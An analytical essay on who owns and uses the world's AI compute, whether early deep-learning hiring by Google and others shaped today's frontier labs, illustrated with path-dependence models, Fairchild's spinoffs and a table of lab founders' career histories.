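Five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google held the most, about a quarter of the world total, because Epoch AI counts the TPUs Google designs for itself as well as the chips it buys from Nvidia.

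The researchers worked out chip sales from the accounts of Nvidia and other suppliers, then divided the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. To add up chips of different designs, they converted each into its equivalent in Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by comparing the maximum number of 8-bit operations each can do per second. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

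That comparison ignores differences in memory and software, which can make a chip better or worse. The accounts also record chips when the supplier delivers them, sometimes weeks or months before anyone switches them on. Outside investors own part of some data centres that the estimates assign to a technology company. These problems are unlikely to overturn the main finding, since 71 per cent is well above half, but the rise of eight points in under two years is less certain.

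### Who uses them

Chip owners and chip users are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much compute five labs used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Lab | Compute used, in millions of H100s | 90 per cent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
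| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI lab, then xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI, now part of SpaceX |

OpenAI's figure is among the most reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew faster than its power, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more with the same power. The range for Google DeepMind is much wider because Google does not say how it divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's apparent lead over Google DeepMind could easily be an error in the estimates.

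The evidence for Anthropic's figure conflicts. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at about 70 per cent of OpenAI's, but reports of the two companies' cloud bills suggest just over 40 per cent. Anthropic may have added a lot of capacity late in the year, which would explain some of the gap.

The same five labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's May analysis, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the September estimates for the five labs, which total 6.1 million, come to 38 per cent of that. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share is 51 per cent. "Less than half" is therefore a reasonable best guess, but it isn't certain.

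Many of the remaining chips run software that has little to do with frontier models. Meta and Google use large numbers of them to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Smaller labs use others, as do companies that run downloadable models or make software for images, biology and robots.

### Why owning chips is different from running a lab

Microsoft and Amazon are among the four largest owners of AI compute, and both have their own labs, but Epoch AI judges those labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. Money and chips were evidently not enough to put every hyperscaler at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any chips, but they make two of the three strongest model families using rented compute.

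A company that rents out its chips cannot use them itself for the length of the contract. Amazon cannot train its Nova models on the chips that Anthropic is renting, and it doesn't choose what Anthropic trains on them. It can still decide whom to supply next, and it earns money whichever of its customers does well. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which also runs Gemini for companies. It has rented chips to both OpenAI and Anthropic, its two strongest competitors.

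SpaceX has moved in the same direction. Before the merger, xAI was the only large independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. In 2026 it agreed to rent Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, while planning a much larger expansion of its second site. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. It could take the machines back, but for now it is using its large supply of chips to earn money from labs with better models.

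The balance between owners and renters could change within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their use was growing faster than the total. The May analysis includes an illustration in which the two companies start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. This is not a forecast, because sustaining that growth would be very expensive. But if it came close to happening, the cloud companies would depend on two customers for most of their AI business, and those customers could bargain harder.

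### Where the early hirers stand

Of the three developers with the strongest models, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only Google was hiring for most of the period from 2012 to 2015. OpenAI was announced in December 2015, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google has a financial stake in Anthropic and rents computing power to both companies. Microsoft and Amazon did less of the early hiring than Google. They now have a great deal of compute and large stakes in other developers, but their own models are weaker.

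| Firm | What it did in 2012–2015 | Its own models at the end of 2026 | AI compute it owns | Shares in rival labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Bought DNNresearch and DeepMind | Among the three strongest families | The most of any firm, about a quarter of the world's at the end of 2025 | 13.4 per cent of Anthropic |
| Facebook, now Meta | Built a lab under Yann LeCun | Behind the leaders, with heavy spending to catch up | About a tenth of the world's | None known |
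| Baidu | Built labs in Beijing and Silicon Valley; hired Andrew Ng | Makes the Ernie models; not among the leaders | Not among the five largest owners | None known |
| Microsoft | Went from four deep learning experts to 70 in three years | Behind Google's and Meta's | One of the four largest owners | About 27 per cent of OpenAI in March 2026; some of Anthropic |
| Amazon | Set up a machine learning lab in three cities | Nova models, behind Google's and Meta's | One of the four largest owners | 14.6 per cent of Anthropic |
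| Twitter, now X | Bought Madbits and Whetlab | Part of SpaceX, whose models are behind the leaders | SpaceX has large data centres in Memphis | None known |
| Apple | Bought VocalIQ and Perceptio | Not among the leaders | Not among the five largest owners | None known |

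## What would it mean for the early hires to have decided control?

Baidu and Facebook hired early but are not among today's leaders, which include two later entrants, OpenAI and Anthropic. Hiring early was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a firm to gain control. But the hiring could still have indirectly shaped who has control today, for instance through people who later left Google.

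### What "decided" could mean

The claim could be about concentration, meaning how few organisations can train the best models, or about identity, meaning which people and firms can. An event can change one without changing the other. If Google had dropped out of the DNNresearch auction, Baidu would probably have won, and Geoffrey Hinton and his students would have worked for a different large company. Different firms might lead AI today as a result, but there is little reason to think that more firms would.

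The answer also depends on what would have happened instead. Baidu could plausibly have won the auction, but it is much less plausible that all the researchers would have stayed at universities, because several rich firms wanted them at once. Yet anyone who blames the hiring for today's concentration of control has to compare the present with something like this second scenario.

The hiring was necessary for today's concentration if control of frontier AI would be more widely spread without it. It was sufficient if it would have concentrated control whatever happened later, even if compute had stayed cheap. The hiring and the cost of compute might each have been sufficient. In that case neither was necessary, and control would be about as concentrated today without the hiring.

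A weaker claim is that the hiring made some outcome more likely. This is easier to defend, but it means little without an estimate of how much more likely. Buying DeepMind arguably decided a lot if it raised Google's chance of being a leading lab in 2026 from 10 to 60 per cent, but not much if it raised that chance from 50 to 55 per cent.

### Four explanations

On the lock-in view, firms that hired early gained a lead that kept them in control. Fears of an "intellectual monopoly" at Google reflected this view.

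On the compute view, the rising cost of compute would have concentrated control no matter who hired the early researchers. Max Welling's grant reviewers were already making a similar point about Google's resources in 2013.

On the lineage view, the early hires shaped control through people who left to found or lead rival labs. The economist Steven Klepper made this kind of argument about carmakers and chipmakers.

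On the reaction view, the early deals provoked others to found rivals, most importantly OpenAI, whose founders intended it as a counterweight to Google. Metz's description of the DNNresearch auction as a "starting gun" is close to this view, although the first firms to react already existed.

| View | What it mainly explains | Early hirers | Latecomers with money | People who left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
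| Lock-in | Which firms lead, and why so few do | Keep their lead | Fail to catch up, even with plenty of chips | Seldom build a leading lab |
| Compute | Why so few labs lead | Lead only if they can also pay for chips | Catch up | Succeed only with a rich backer |
| Lineage | Which people lead | May lose their lead | Catch up if they hire or fund the early hirers' former staff | Run many more of the top labs than their numbers would suggest |
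| Reaction | Which rivals exist | Face rivals that set out to oppose them | Enter because the early deals worried them | Join rivals partly to limit a former employer's power |

Several of these can be true together. High costs could have limited the frontier to a few labs while the early hires determined who ran them. OpenAI may be a case of both lineage and reaction, because Ilya Sutskever left Google to help found a competing lab. A reaction could also have reduced concentration by adding a lab, or increased it by starting a race that only rich organisations could afford.

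The lock-in and lineage views are harder to combine, because a firm has not kept its lead if its former staff have taken it elsewhere. Google had both the researchers and the chips, so its success does little to settle whether lock-in or compute mattered more. Firms with only one of the two are better evidence.

### How a small lead can become permanent

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) called a series of economic changes path-dependent if events in the distant past, including accidents, can strongly affect the final outcome. The best-known model of how this can happen is in Arthur's (1989) *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

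In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B, for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Someone who prefers A gets a value of a + r·nA from choosing A and b + r·nB from choosing B. Here a and b are the chooser's own values for the two technologies, r is the gain from each earlier adopter, and nA and nB are the numbers who have already adopted each. This person switches to B when b + r·nB is greater than a + r·nA, which is the same as:

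nB − nA > (a − b)/r

If a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.5, B's lead has to be more than 4, so a person who prefers A switches to B once B is five ahead. If people who prefer B have the opposite values, they switch to A once A is five ahead. Until then the lead goes up or down by one at random, which *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* analyses as a random walk. Once either technology is five ahead, everyone chooses it from then on.

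With these numbers, one technology wins after 25 choices on average. Each has an even chance at the start, but one that gets two choices ahead has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Luck matters less if one technology has wider appeal. If 60 per cent of the people arriving prefer A, A wins about 88 per cent of the time.

Early accidents no longer matter if earlier adopters add nothing to a technology's value. Everyone then follows their own preference, and the market ends up evenly split. In an earlier version of the model (Arthur, 1983, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*), both technologies can also survive if the gains from further adoption level off.

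### Researchers choosing employers

Researchers are a little like the people in this model because they care who their colleagues will be. Hinton, for example, chose Google partly because of Jeff Dean's group. For a researcher choosing between two labs, a and b would be the appeal of each lab, leaving aside the people there, and r would be the value of each colleague.

If r is 0.1 instead of 0.5, a lab needs a lead of 21 people instead of five, and reaching that lead takes 441 choices on average. By estimates at the time, the world had between 50 and a few hundred deep learning experts in early 2014, so lock-in among the original experts was plausible only if each of them cared a lot about where the others worked.

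Unlike Arthur's choosers, researchers can also leave. Suppose a researcher values a large lab at 8 and a new one at 10, has nine colleagues at the large lab, and gains 0.5 from working with each of them. Staying is worth 12.5 and leaving alone is worth 10, but leaving with six of the colleagues is worth 13. Researchers who would each rather be elsewhere can therefore remain at a lab until several of them agree to leave together. This may help explain why OpenAI began with a group of researchers and Anthropic with seven co-founders.

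Departures may encourage more departures. In *Spinoffs and the mobility of U.S. merchant semiconductor inventors*, Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso used patent records to follow inventors between chip firms. They attribute much of the high mobility in Silicon Valley to firms founded there by former employees of other chipmakers.

Arthur also left out prices, but an unpopular employer can offer more money, as OpenAI did the day after it opened. The value of extra colleagues probably levels off too, since a researcher can work closely with only so many people. By Arthur's reasoning, several labs could then coexist. The model explains why a few early hires might attract others to Google, but it gives little reason to expect that nearly everyone would stay there.

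### Did the early hiring rule out something better?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis object that people often assert harmful lock-in without showing that a better outcome was available. They distinguish three cases. An early choice can have lasting effects that do no harm, it can turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen, or it can be a mistake that someone could have recognised and avoided. Only the last is a market failure, and they argue that writers often claim it when their evidence supports only one of the other two.

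Liebowitz and Margolis take their main example from Arthur. The first person to choose gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from B. That person chooses A, and so does everyone after, although B would be better for all of them once more than 30 people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that anyone who knew this could make money from it. They imagine A and B as places where firms might settle, each with a single landowner. The owner at B could subsidise the first firms to arrive and recover the cost from later ones. If 100 firms were going to settle, the owner at B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting them, while the owner at A could spend only 1,450.

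Google's purchase of DNNresearch may have worked in a similar way. Google paid for three people whose presence could help it recruit others. A rival that expected to build a better lab could have spent more, and Baidu nearly did.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute a popular example of lock-in, the victory of VHS video recorders over Sony's Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, and within months they were outselling Betamax. The formats were technically similar, but VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer. Sony's head start did not protect it from a product that buyers preferred.

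To show that the early hiring caused harmful lock-in, a critic would have to describe a better arrangement that somebody could have brought about. One candidate is publicly funded university labs with their own computers. Adam Coates's cheap system at Stanford suggests that this was feasible for a while. It is much less clear whether universities could have kept up as costs rose.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is about wasted wealth, but control raises other concerns. People may reasonably object to a few firms holding great power even if those firms make excellent products. An early event can also decide who holds that power without making anyone poorer. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt claims of economic harm, but not to dismiss path dependence.

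### Fairchild Semiconductor

Klepper describes how a firm can train the leaders of an industry and then lose its own lead. He calls a new firm a "spinoff" if its founder had worked for another firm in the same industry. *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper 2009) traces the origins of American chipmakers and finds that Fairchild Semiconductor, which opened in Silicon Valley in 1957, had 24 spinoffs by 1986.

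Fairchild and Texas Instruments each invented the integrated circuit, a whole electronic circuit on one chip, but Fairchild's share of the American chip market never exceeded 13 per cent. By 1980 it was down to 7 per cent, while four of its spinoffs, Intel, National Semiconductor, AMD and Signetics, together had 32 per cent.

| | Fairchild | Texas Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Market share in 1966 | 13 per cent | 17 per cent |
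| Market share in 1980 | 7 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Market share in 1985 | 5 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Spinoffs with large enough sales to appear in industry rankings | 14 | 3 |

The last row leaves out ten of Fairchild's spinoffs because Klepper had a full list of small firms only for Silicon Valley, and Texas Instruments was in Dallas. Even so, the difference is large. Texas Instruments was just as early and stayed ahead for decades, but it produced few rivals.

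*Silicon Valley Chip off the Old Detroit Bloc* (Klepper, 2007) attributes many of the departures from Fairchild to its managers. Signetics began because Fairchild was slow to develop integrated circuits, fearing they would compete with its customers' products. Meagre stock options contributed to the departures that built up National, and AMD's founders left after Fairchild brought in managers from outside. Gordon Moore helped to found Intel partly because Fairchild led research on a new type of chip but could not turn it into products. Noam Shazeer's frustration at Google, before he first left, was much like Moore's. After these departures from Fairchild, Schlumberger, a French company, bought it and put in managers who knew little about chips. National eventually bought what remained.

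Poor management therefore probably contributed to both the spinoffs and Fairchild's decline, so the spinoffs need not have caused the decline. It is also unclear how much the founders learned at Fairchild. Klepper found that spinoffs from the 20 largest chipmakers were 84 per cent less likely than other new firms to leave the business in a given year, but this may be because successful firms hired more able people, who would have done well anywhere. The figure is probably also inflated, because Klepper had full information on founders only for firms with large sales, which tend to last longer.

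The same doubt applies to the lineage view of AI. If most leading labs have founders who once worked at Google, Google may have taught them something important, or it may only have hired many of the best people in a small field. The strongest evidence for the lineage view would be specific skills, contacts or ideas that the founders got from their early employers and could not easily have found elsewhere.

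Klepper saw a similar pattern among Detroit carmakers, where many of the later leaders came from Olds Motor Works and a few other early firms. A later conference paper, *Scaling Production*, questions his explanation of it and notes that his analysis relies mainly on how long firms survived.

Google's position also differs from Fairchild's. Klepper found that customers and venture capitalists supplied most of the money for the leading chip spinoffs in Silicon Valley. Google is a shareholder in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, so it can profit from a rival's success and retain some influence over it.

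## How many of today's lab founders came through the early hires?

Of the 58 people who founded eleven newer AI labs or took charge of their research, only eight had joined Google, DeepMind, Facebook or Baidu during the early hiring of 2012 to 2015. In all, 29 had previously worked for one of those firms. Of the 29 who had not, eight had been there only as students and 21 had no tie to them.

### The founders and where they came from

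The table sorts people by what they had done before they started the lab. It includes everyone OpenAI named as a founder or co-chair at its launch, plus Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. For Anthropic, it includes the seven co-founders who share the founders' votes, although some lists add an eighth, Ben Mann. For Advanced Machine Intelligence, which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, it includes LeCun as well as the chief executive and the chief science officer. Durk Kingma counts as an intern because Google helped fund his doctorate.

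| Lab | Joined in 2012–2015 | Joined earlier or later | Interned only | No tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Tom Brown, Chris Olah | – | Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish |
| OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever | – | Andrej Karpathy, Durk Kingma, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba | Sam Altman, Trevor Blackwell, Greg Brockman, Vicki Cheung, Elon Musk, Jakub Pachocki, Pamela Vagata |
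| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | – | Daniel Levy | Daniel Gross |
| Thinking Machines | Andrew Tulloch | Luke Metz, Barret Zoph | John Schulman | Mira Murati, Lilian Weng |
| xAI | – | Igor Babuschkin, Zihang Dai, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen, Christian Szegedy, Tony Wu | Jimmy Ba, Guodong Zhang | Kyle Kosic, Elon Musk, Ross Nordeen, Greg Yang |
| Mistral | – | Timothée Lacroix, Guillaume Lample, Arthur Mensch | – | – |
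| Moonshot | – | Wu Yuxin | Yang Zhilin | Zhou Xinyu |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | Liang Wenfeng |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Lasse Espeholt, David Silver | Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh | – | Heather Gorham, Alexandre Laterre |
| Advanced Machine Intelligence | Alexandre LeBrun, Yann LeCun | Saining Xie | – | – |
| Discovery Loop | Oriol Vinyals | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le | – | – |
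| People, each counted once | 8 | 21 | 8 | 21 |

Some founders could go in a different column. Olah was an intern at Google Brain before the end of 2015 and a researcher there afterwards, and the exact dates when Kroiss, Lacroix and Apps joined their firms are hard to establish. Counting all four as early hires would raise that group from eight to 12, about a fifth of the total. Vagata had been an engineer at Facebook, and Apple bought Gross's start-up Cue in 2013, but neither was known for deep learning. Yang of xAI came from Microsoft, which the count leaves out. Including these three would raise the number of former employees from 29 to 32.

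The choice of which labs to count makes a bigger difference. Silver, LeCun and Dean were famous for their work at DeepMind, Facebook and Google, so the companies they started were almost certain to have strong ties to those firms. If their three companies are left out, 17 of the remaining 44 people (39 per cent) had worked at one of the early hirers. Only three of the 44, Sutskever, Amodei and Tulloch, had joined one in 2012–2015.

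OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that now rival Google, have weaker ties to the early hirers than most labs do. Only four of their 19 founders and chief scientists had been employees of an early hirer. But two of the four were Sutskever, who directed OpenAI's research from the start, and Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Counting everyone equally probably understates how much the early hires mattered at these two labs, because some co-founders had much smaller roles than Sutskever and Amodei.

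Many founders have closer ties to OpenAI than to Google. Of the 16 founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, all but Gross had worked at OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees have thus founded rival labs, much as former Fairchild employees founded rival chipmakers. Google influenced these labs partly through people whom OpenAI had recruited from Google.

DeepSeek is the only lab in the table without a founder from one of the early hirers. Its founder, Liang, came from a Chinese hedge fund. He is only one person, so the careers of DeepSeek's researchers are better evidence than his of how much the lab owed to American firms.

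### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever has the most direct link to the early deals. Google hired him when it bought DNNresearch in 2013, and he spent almost three years at Google Brain. His best-known work there was sequence-to-sequence learning, which he invented with Le and Vinyals. In this method, one network turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and another generates a translation from them one word at a time.

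Ilya Sutskever left Google for OpenAI at the end of 2015 and led research there for more than eight years. He left OpenAI in 2024, months after he and other directors tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy.

Sutskever worked on language at Google and found two strong collaborators there, but it is less clear that Google made him someone who could lead a lab. Before he arrived, he had helped build AlexNet, and in 2011 he, James Martens and Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network in Toronto to write text by predicting one character at a time. OpenAI's language models work in a similar way, but predict pieces of words instead of characters. Sutskever would have been an obvious person to recruit in 2015 even if he had stayed at a university.

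Hinton was mainly responsible for training Sutskever. Google's purchase of their company may have mattered more because it gave Sutskever colleagues and a job he could leave. But OpenAI's founders knew of his work independently of Google, and they might well have hired him from Toronto.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei is better evidence that the early hirers trained future founders, although he probably learned more at Baidu than at Google. He studied how groups of nerve cells behave together for his doctorate at Princeton, then did research at Stanford's medical school. In November 2014 he joined the Silicon Valley lab that Andrew Ng had opened for Baidu six months earlier.

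Amodei had little record in deep learning before he joined Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition. He has said that he noticed the system improving steadily as the team gave it more data, made the network larger and trained it for longer. That observation became central to his later work at OpenAI.

Amodei moved to Google Brain about a year later and stayed for less than a year. In 2016 he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how AI systems might cause accidents. His co-authors included Olah, then at Google, who later helped found Anthropic, and Schulman, who had already helped found OpenAI. Amodei joined OpenAI that summer, rose to lead its research, and left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic.

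Dario Amodei might have learned about training larger networks on more data without joining Baidu, since speech recognition researchers at several companies were doing it. He and all six of his co-founders also worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic. Still, he went from biology to leading a frontier lab by way of two early hirers, and he later used what he learned at Baidu. Baidu itself got little lasting advantage from it, because he left within a year.

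### The slide from Jeff Dean's pitch

In August 2026 Dean published slides that he and his co-founders had used to raise money for Discovery Loop. One slide lists AI founders who had worked in their teams at Google. *Google just funded the startup its 4 best people left to build* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the slide is headed "Management/Team Building experience" and includes founders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Mistral. Leiphone's *Jeff Dean 创业路演 PPT，惊现 34 位创始人，谷歌系人才占领半壁江山* counts 34 founders.

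The slide is useful because the people who compiled it knew who had worked for them. But they wanted to impress investors. In the announcement he published with Jacobs, Dean explained that the group had made the slides for "a handful of VC [venture capital] firms". A long list of successful former colleagues made a good pitch, and the group had no reason to leave out people with weak ties.

Some of the ties are weak. 听雨 (2026), in *Jeff Dean创业BP曝光，杨植麟也在上面！硅谷VC抢破头送钱*, identifies several people on the slide, including Yang of Moonshot, who worked with Le's team as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University; Zhang of xAI, who interned at Google Brain and DeepMind; and Amodei, who spent less than a year at Google.

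The list also includes Mensch, a Mistral founder who was not on Dean's staff and was hired after the early deals. He joined DeepMind in 2020, when it was still separate from Google Brain, and worked with Vinyals on language models. Including him makes sense in a pitch for four people who had all managed or worked with large teams, but he is not an example of what Google gained by hiring researchers in 2012–2015.

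Reports disagree about the size of Google Brain. 听雨 and Dominguez both cite the slide for a peak of about 600 people, while Leiphone writes that the team grew quickly to 1,001. The slide's figure is more likely about 600, because two accounts agree on it and both also give about 4,400 for all the research and AI teams Dean later managed. 听雨 adds that Vinyals had managed about 250 people and Le about 60.

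These numbers cannot show how likely Google's researchers were to become founders. Dividing the 34 founders by the peak team sizes of 600 and 4,400 gives almost 6 per cent and less than 1 per cent. Both rates are misleading because many more people came and went over 15 years. A proper rate would need to include every former employee and intern.

The slide also mixes frontier labs with more specialised companies, such as Physical Intelligence, which makes AI for robots. A former Google researcher founding a robotics company is evidence that Google attracted or trained talented people, but it is little evidence of who controls the most capable general-purpose models.

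Even so, an internship can matter. At Google, Yang and Dai developed Transformer-XL, a language model that could use longer passages by carrying information from one stretch of text to the next. 听雨 notes that users first knew Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, for handling long texts. Skill in building models that handle long texts is the kind of specific skill that would support the lineage view, though Moonshot later used different methods to do this.

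Yang could also have learned much of this at Carnegie Mellon. One of his supervisors there was Russ Salakhutdinov, the former Hinton student whom Toronto's computer science department had turned down. Salakhutdinov also co-authored Transformer-XL, so Google and Carnegie Mellon share the credit for that work.

### Who left Google in 2026

Several senior researchers left Google in 2026, but most of them had not joined in 2012–2015. Dean and Ghemawat had been there since 1999 (Kumar, 2026, *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*). Noam Shazeer first joined Google in 2000, Le joined Google Brain in 2011, and John Jumper joined DeepMind in 2017. The exceptions were Silver, who had worked full-time at DeepMind since 2013, and Vinyals, who joined Google Brain that same year.

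| Person | Left Google | Went to |
|---|---|---|
| David Silver | By January 2026 | His own start-up, Ineffable Intelligence |
| Noam Shazeer | Announced in June 2026 | OpenAI |
| John Jumper | Announced in June 2026 | Anthropic |
| Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals | August 2026 | Their own start-up, Discovery Loop |

Silver led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. He plans to use it at Ineffable Intelligence to build AI that far exceeds human ability. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. Six more co-founders joined months later, including four former DeepMind colleagues.

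Three of those four (Apps, Czarnecki and Oh) had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II. Vinyals had led that project. So one DeepMind team supplied founders for two companies in the same year. Their shared project is more informative than a shared employer because these people had worked together on a difficult problem and knew whom they wanted to work with again.

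Ineffable Intelligence's records make its list of founders look somewhat arbitrary. Entrepreneur Geordie Rose incorporated the company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January. The company describes Rose as a friend who helped to set it up, and Silver does not consider him a co-founder. Yet people who joined in September are called co-founders. If only Silver counted, the company would have one founder, who was an early hire, instead of seven founders, two of whom were early hires.

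Discovery Loop's system would propose an experiment, run it, study the result and use that to plan the next one. Dean said the idea had taken shape only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*. But the four had worked together for 14 to 30 years. Alphabet has a stake in the company, so Google has not broken with them completely.

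Current and former employees told Kahn that Google DeepMind was bureaucratic and unwilling to take risks. Shazeer is thought to have made similar complaints in an anonymous memo before he left Google the first time. Kahn also reports a sense that basic science had become a lower priority since ChatGPT appeared, which may have mattered to Jumper. People who leave are more likely than contented colleagues to describe a company this way, but Klepper found much the same complaints among the founders of Fairchild's spinoffs.

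The departures are evidence against a permanent lock-in, but they came late. Silver and Vinyals stayed for more than 12 years after the early hiring. During that time they worked on programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaStar, and Vinyals also worked on the Gemini models. Hiring early gave Google many years of their work, even if it could not keep them indefinitely.

Shazeer and Jumper joined labs that already had strong models and plenty of compute. They may affect the balance between Google and its rivals sooner than Silver or Dean, because a new company has to hire staff and obtain chips before it can train a frontier model.

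### Did the firms train founders or attract them?

The counts do not show whether Google trained these founders or just attracted people who were already very good. Without Google, they might have gathered at Facebook, Microsoft or a university and gone on to found labs.

A rough comparison provides little evidence that the early hirers produced more than their share of founders. In early 2014 technology firms probably employed between a third and two thirds of the important deep learning researchers. Half of the people in the table had worked at an early hirer. The firms' researchers were therefore twice as likely as others to become founders at the low end of that range, and half as likely at the high end.

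The comparison is crude because the 2014 estimate covers a single moment and includes Microsoft, whereas the founders had years to work at one of the firms. The share of leading researchers who had ever worked at one must be higher than the share who worked at one in 2014, so using the lower estimate probably exaggerates the firms' effect. The table also includes people such as Altman and Clark, who were never candidates for a research job.

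Google's residency programme would allow a better test. Dean started it in 2016 because universities were not training AI researchers fast enough, according to Leiphone. Google looked for mathematical and programming ability, enthusiasm for AI and unusual backgrounds, and it took physicists, biologists and university dropouts. Residents got a full salary, a choice of research topic and a mentor such as Dean, Hinton or Le. Zoph and Metz were both residents and later helped to found Thinking Machines.

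Google chose applicants with exceptional ability for its residency, then taught them a subject that many of them had not studied. To separate the effect of selection from that of training, one could compare applicants who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been almost equally able when they applied, so a large difference in their later careers would suggest that the residency itself had helped.

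Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who narrowly got into the residency went on to found an AI lab, compared with seven of every 100 who narrowly missed out. The residency would account for about three of the 10, and the other seven would probably have become founders anyway. Nobody can make this comparison unless Google releases its application records. Because founders are so rare, the comparison might also need to include people who became senior researchers elsewhere.

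Some applicants who missed out would have gone to Facebook or OpenAI, so the test would mainly show whether Google was better than the next best employer. Finding out whether companies in general did more for founders than universities would take a separate comparison. It could follow students who had the same supervisor and similar publications when they graduated, and compare how those who went to a company fared with those who stayed in academic research. This would still be imperfect, since people who want to start a company may be less likely to choose a university post.

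Schulman turned down an offer from DeepMind in 2015 and became a founder of OpenAI instead. He later co-founded Thinking Machines, and he never held a permanent job at one of the early hirers. But he had been an intern at DeepMind, and one person cannot show what usually happens. A study of everyone who turned down such offers would be more convincing.

The case that firms trained future founders, rather than selecting people who were already able, is strongest where someone learned a particular thing at a firm and used it later, as Amodei did with his observations at Baidu. The case for selection is stronger for Sutskever, whose main skills and reputation came from Toronto. Working together may have mattered as much as training or selection. Silver's AlphaStar colleagues were probably talented before DeepMind hired them, but they might never have met otherwise.

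## How did the firms' know-how spread to rivals?

Know-how from Google and the other early hirers reached rivals through published papers, free software and researchers who changed jobs. Since about 2023 the leading labs have disclosed much less about how they build their models. Even so, in December 2026 the best model that anyone could download was only about three months behind the closed models.

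### Papers

Less than two years after the DNNresearch auction, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) published almost everything another lab needed to repeat Google's work on sequence-to-sequence learning, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. They used a public collection of translated sentences and trained a network of 384 million weights for about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs. To keep training stable, they took any adjustment to the weights with a norm (overall size) above 5 and scaled it down to 5. They also disclosed their best trick, feeding in the source sentence backwards, which raised their score on BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones, from 25.9 to 30.6.

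Some of the ideas had come from universities. Sutskever and colleagues credited Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom, then at Oxford, as the first to turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers. They also cited work from Yoshua Bengio's lab in Montreal on attention, a way for a network to focus on the most relevant words.

Rivals soon used the published work. Baidu says it put a neural translation system online in May 2015, 16 months before Google did. In May 2017 Facebook published a network that beat Google's system, scoring 25.2 against 24.6 from English to German and 40.5 against 39.9 from English to French. Those scores appear in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which announced Google's next advance a month later.

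That advance was the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. Earlier translation networks mostly read a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A Transformer uses attention to compare every word with every other word, and in training it can do this for a whole passage at once, which suits GPUs. The larger version scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, compared with the previous best of 26.4 from a group of Facebook networks that used more than three times as much computation.

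"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) also described the training data, settings and training times. The larger model trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs, and the smaller one in 12 hours. Many university labs could have afforded that, so a competitor in 2017 needed little more than the paper to reproduce the models.

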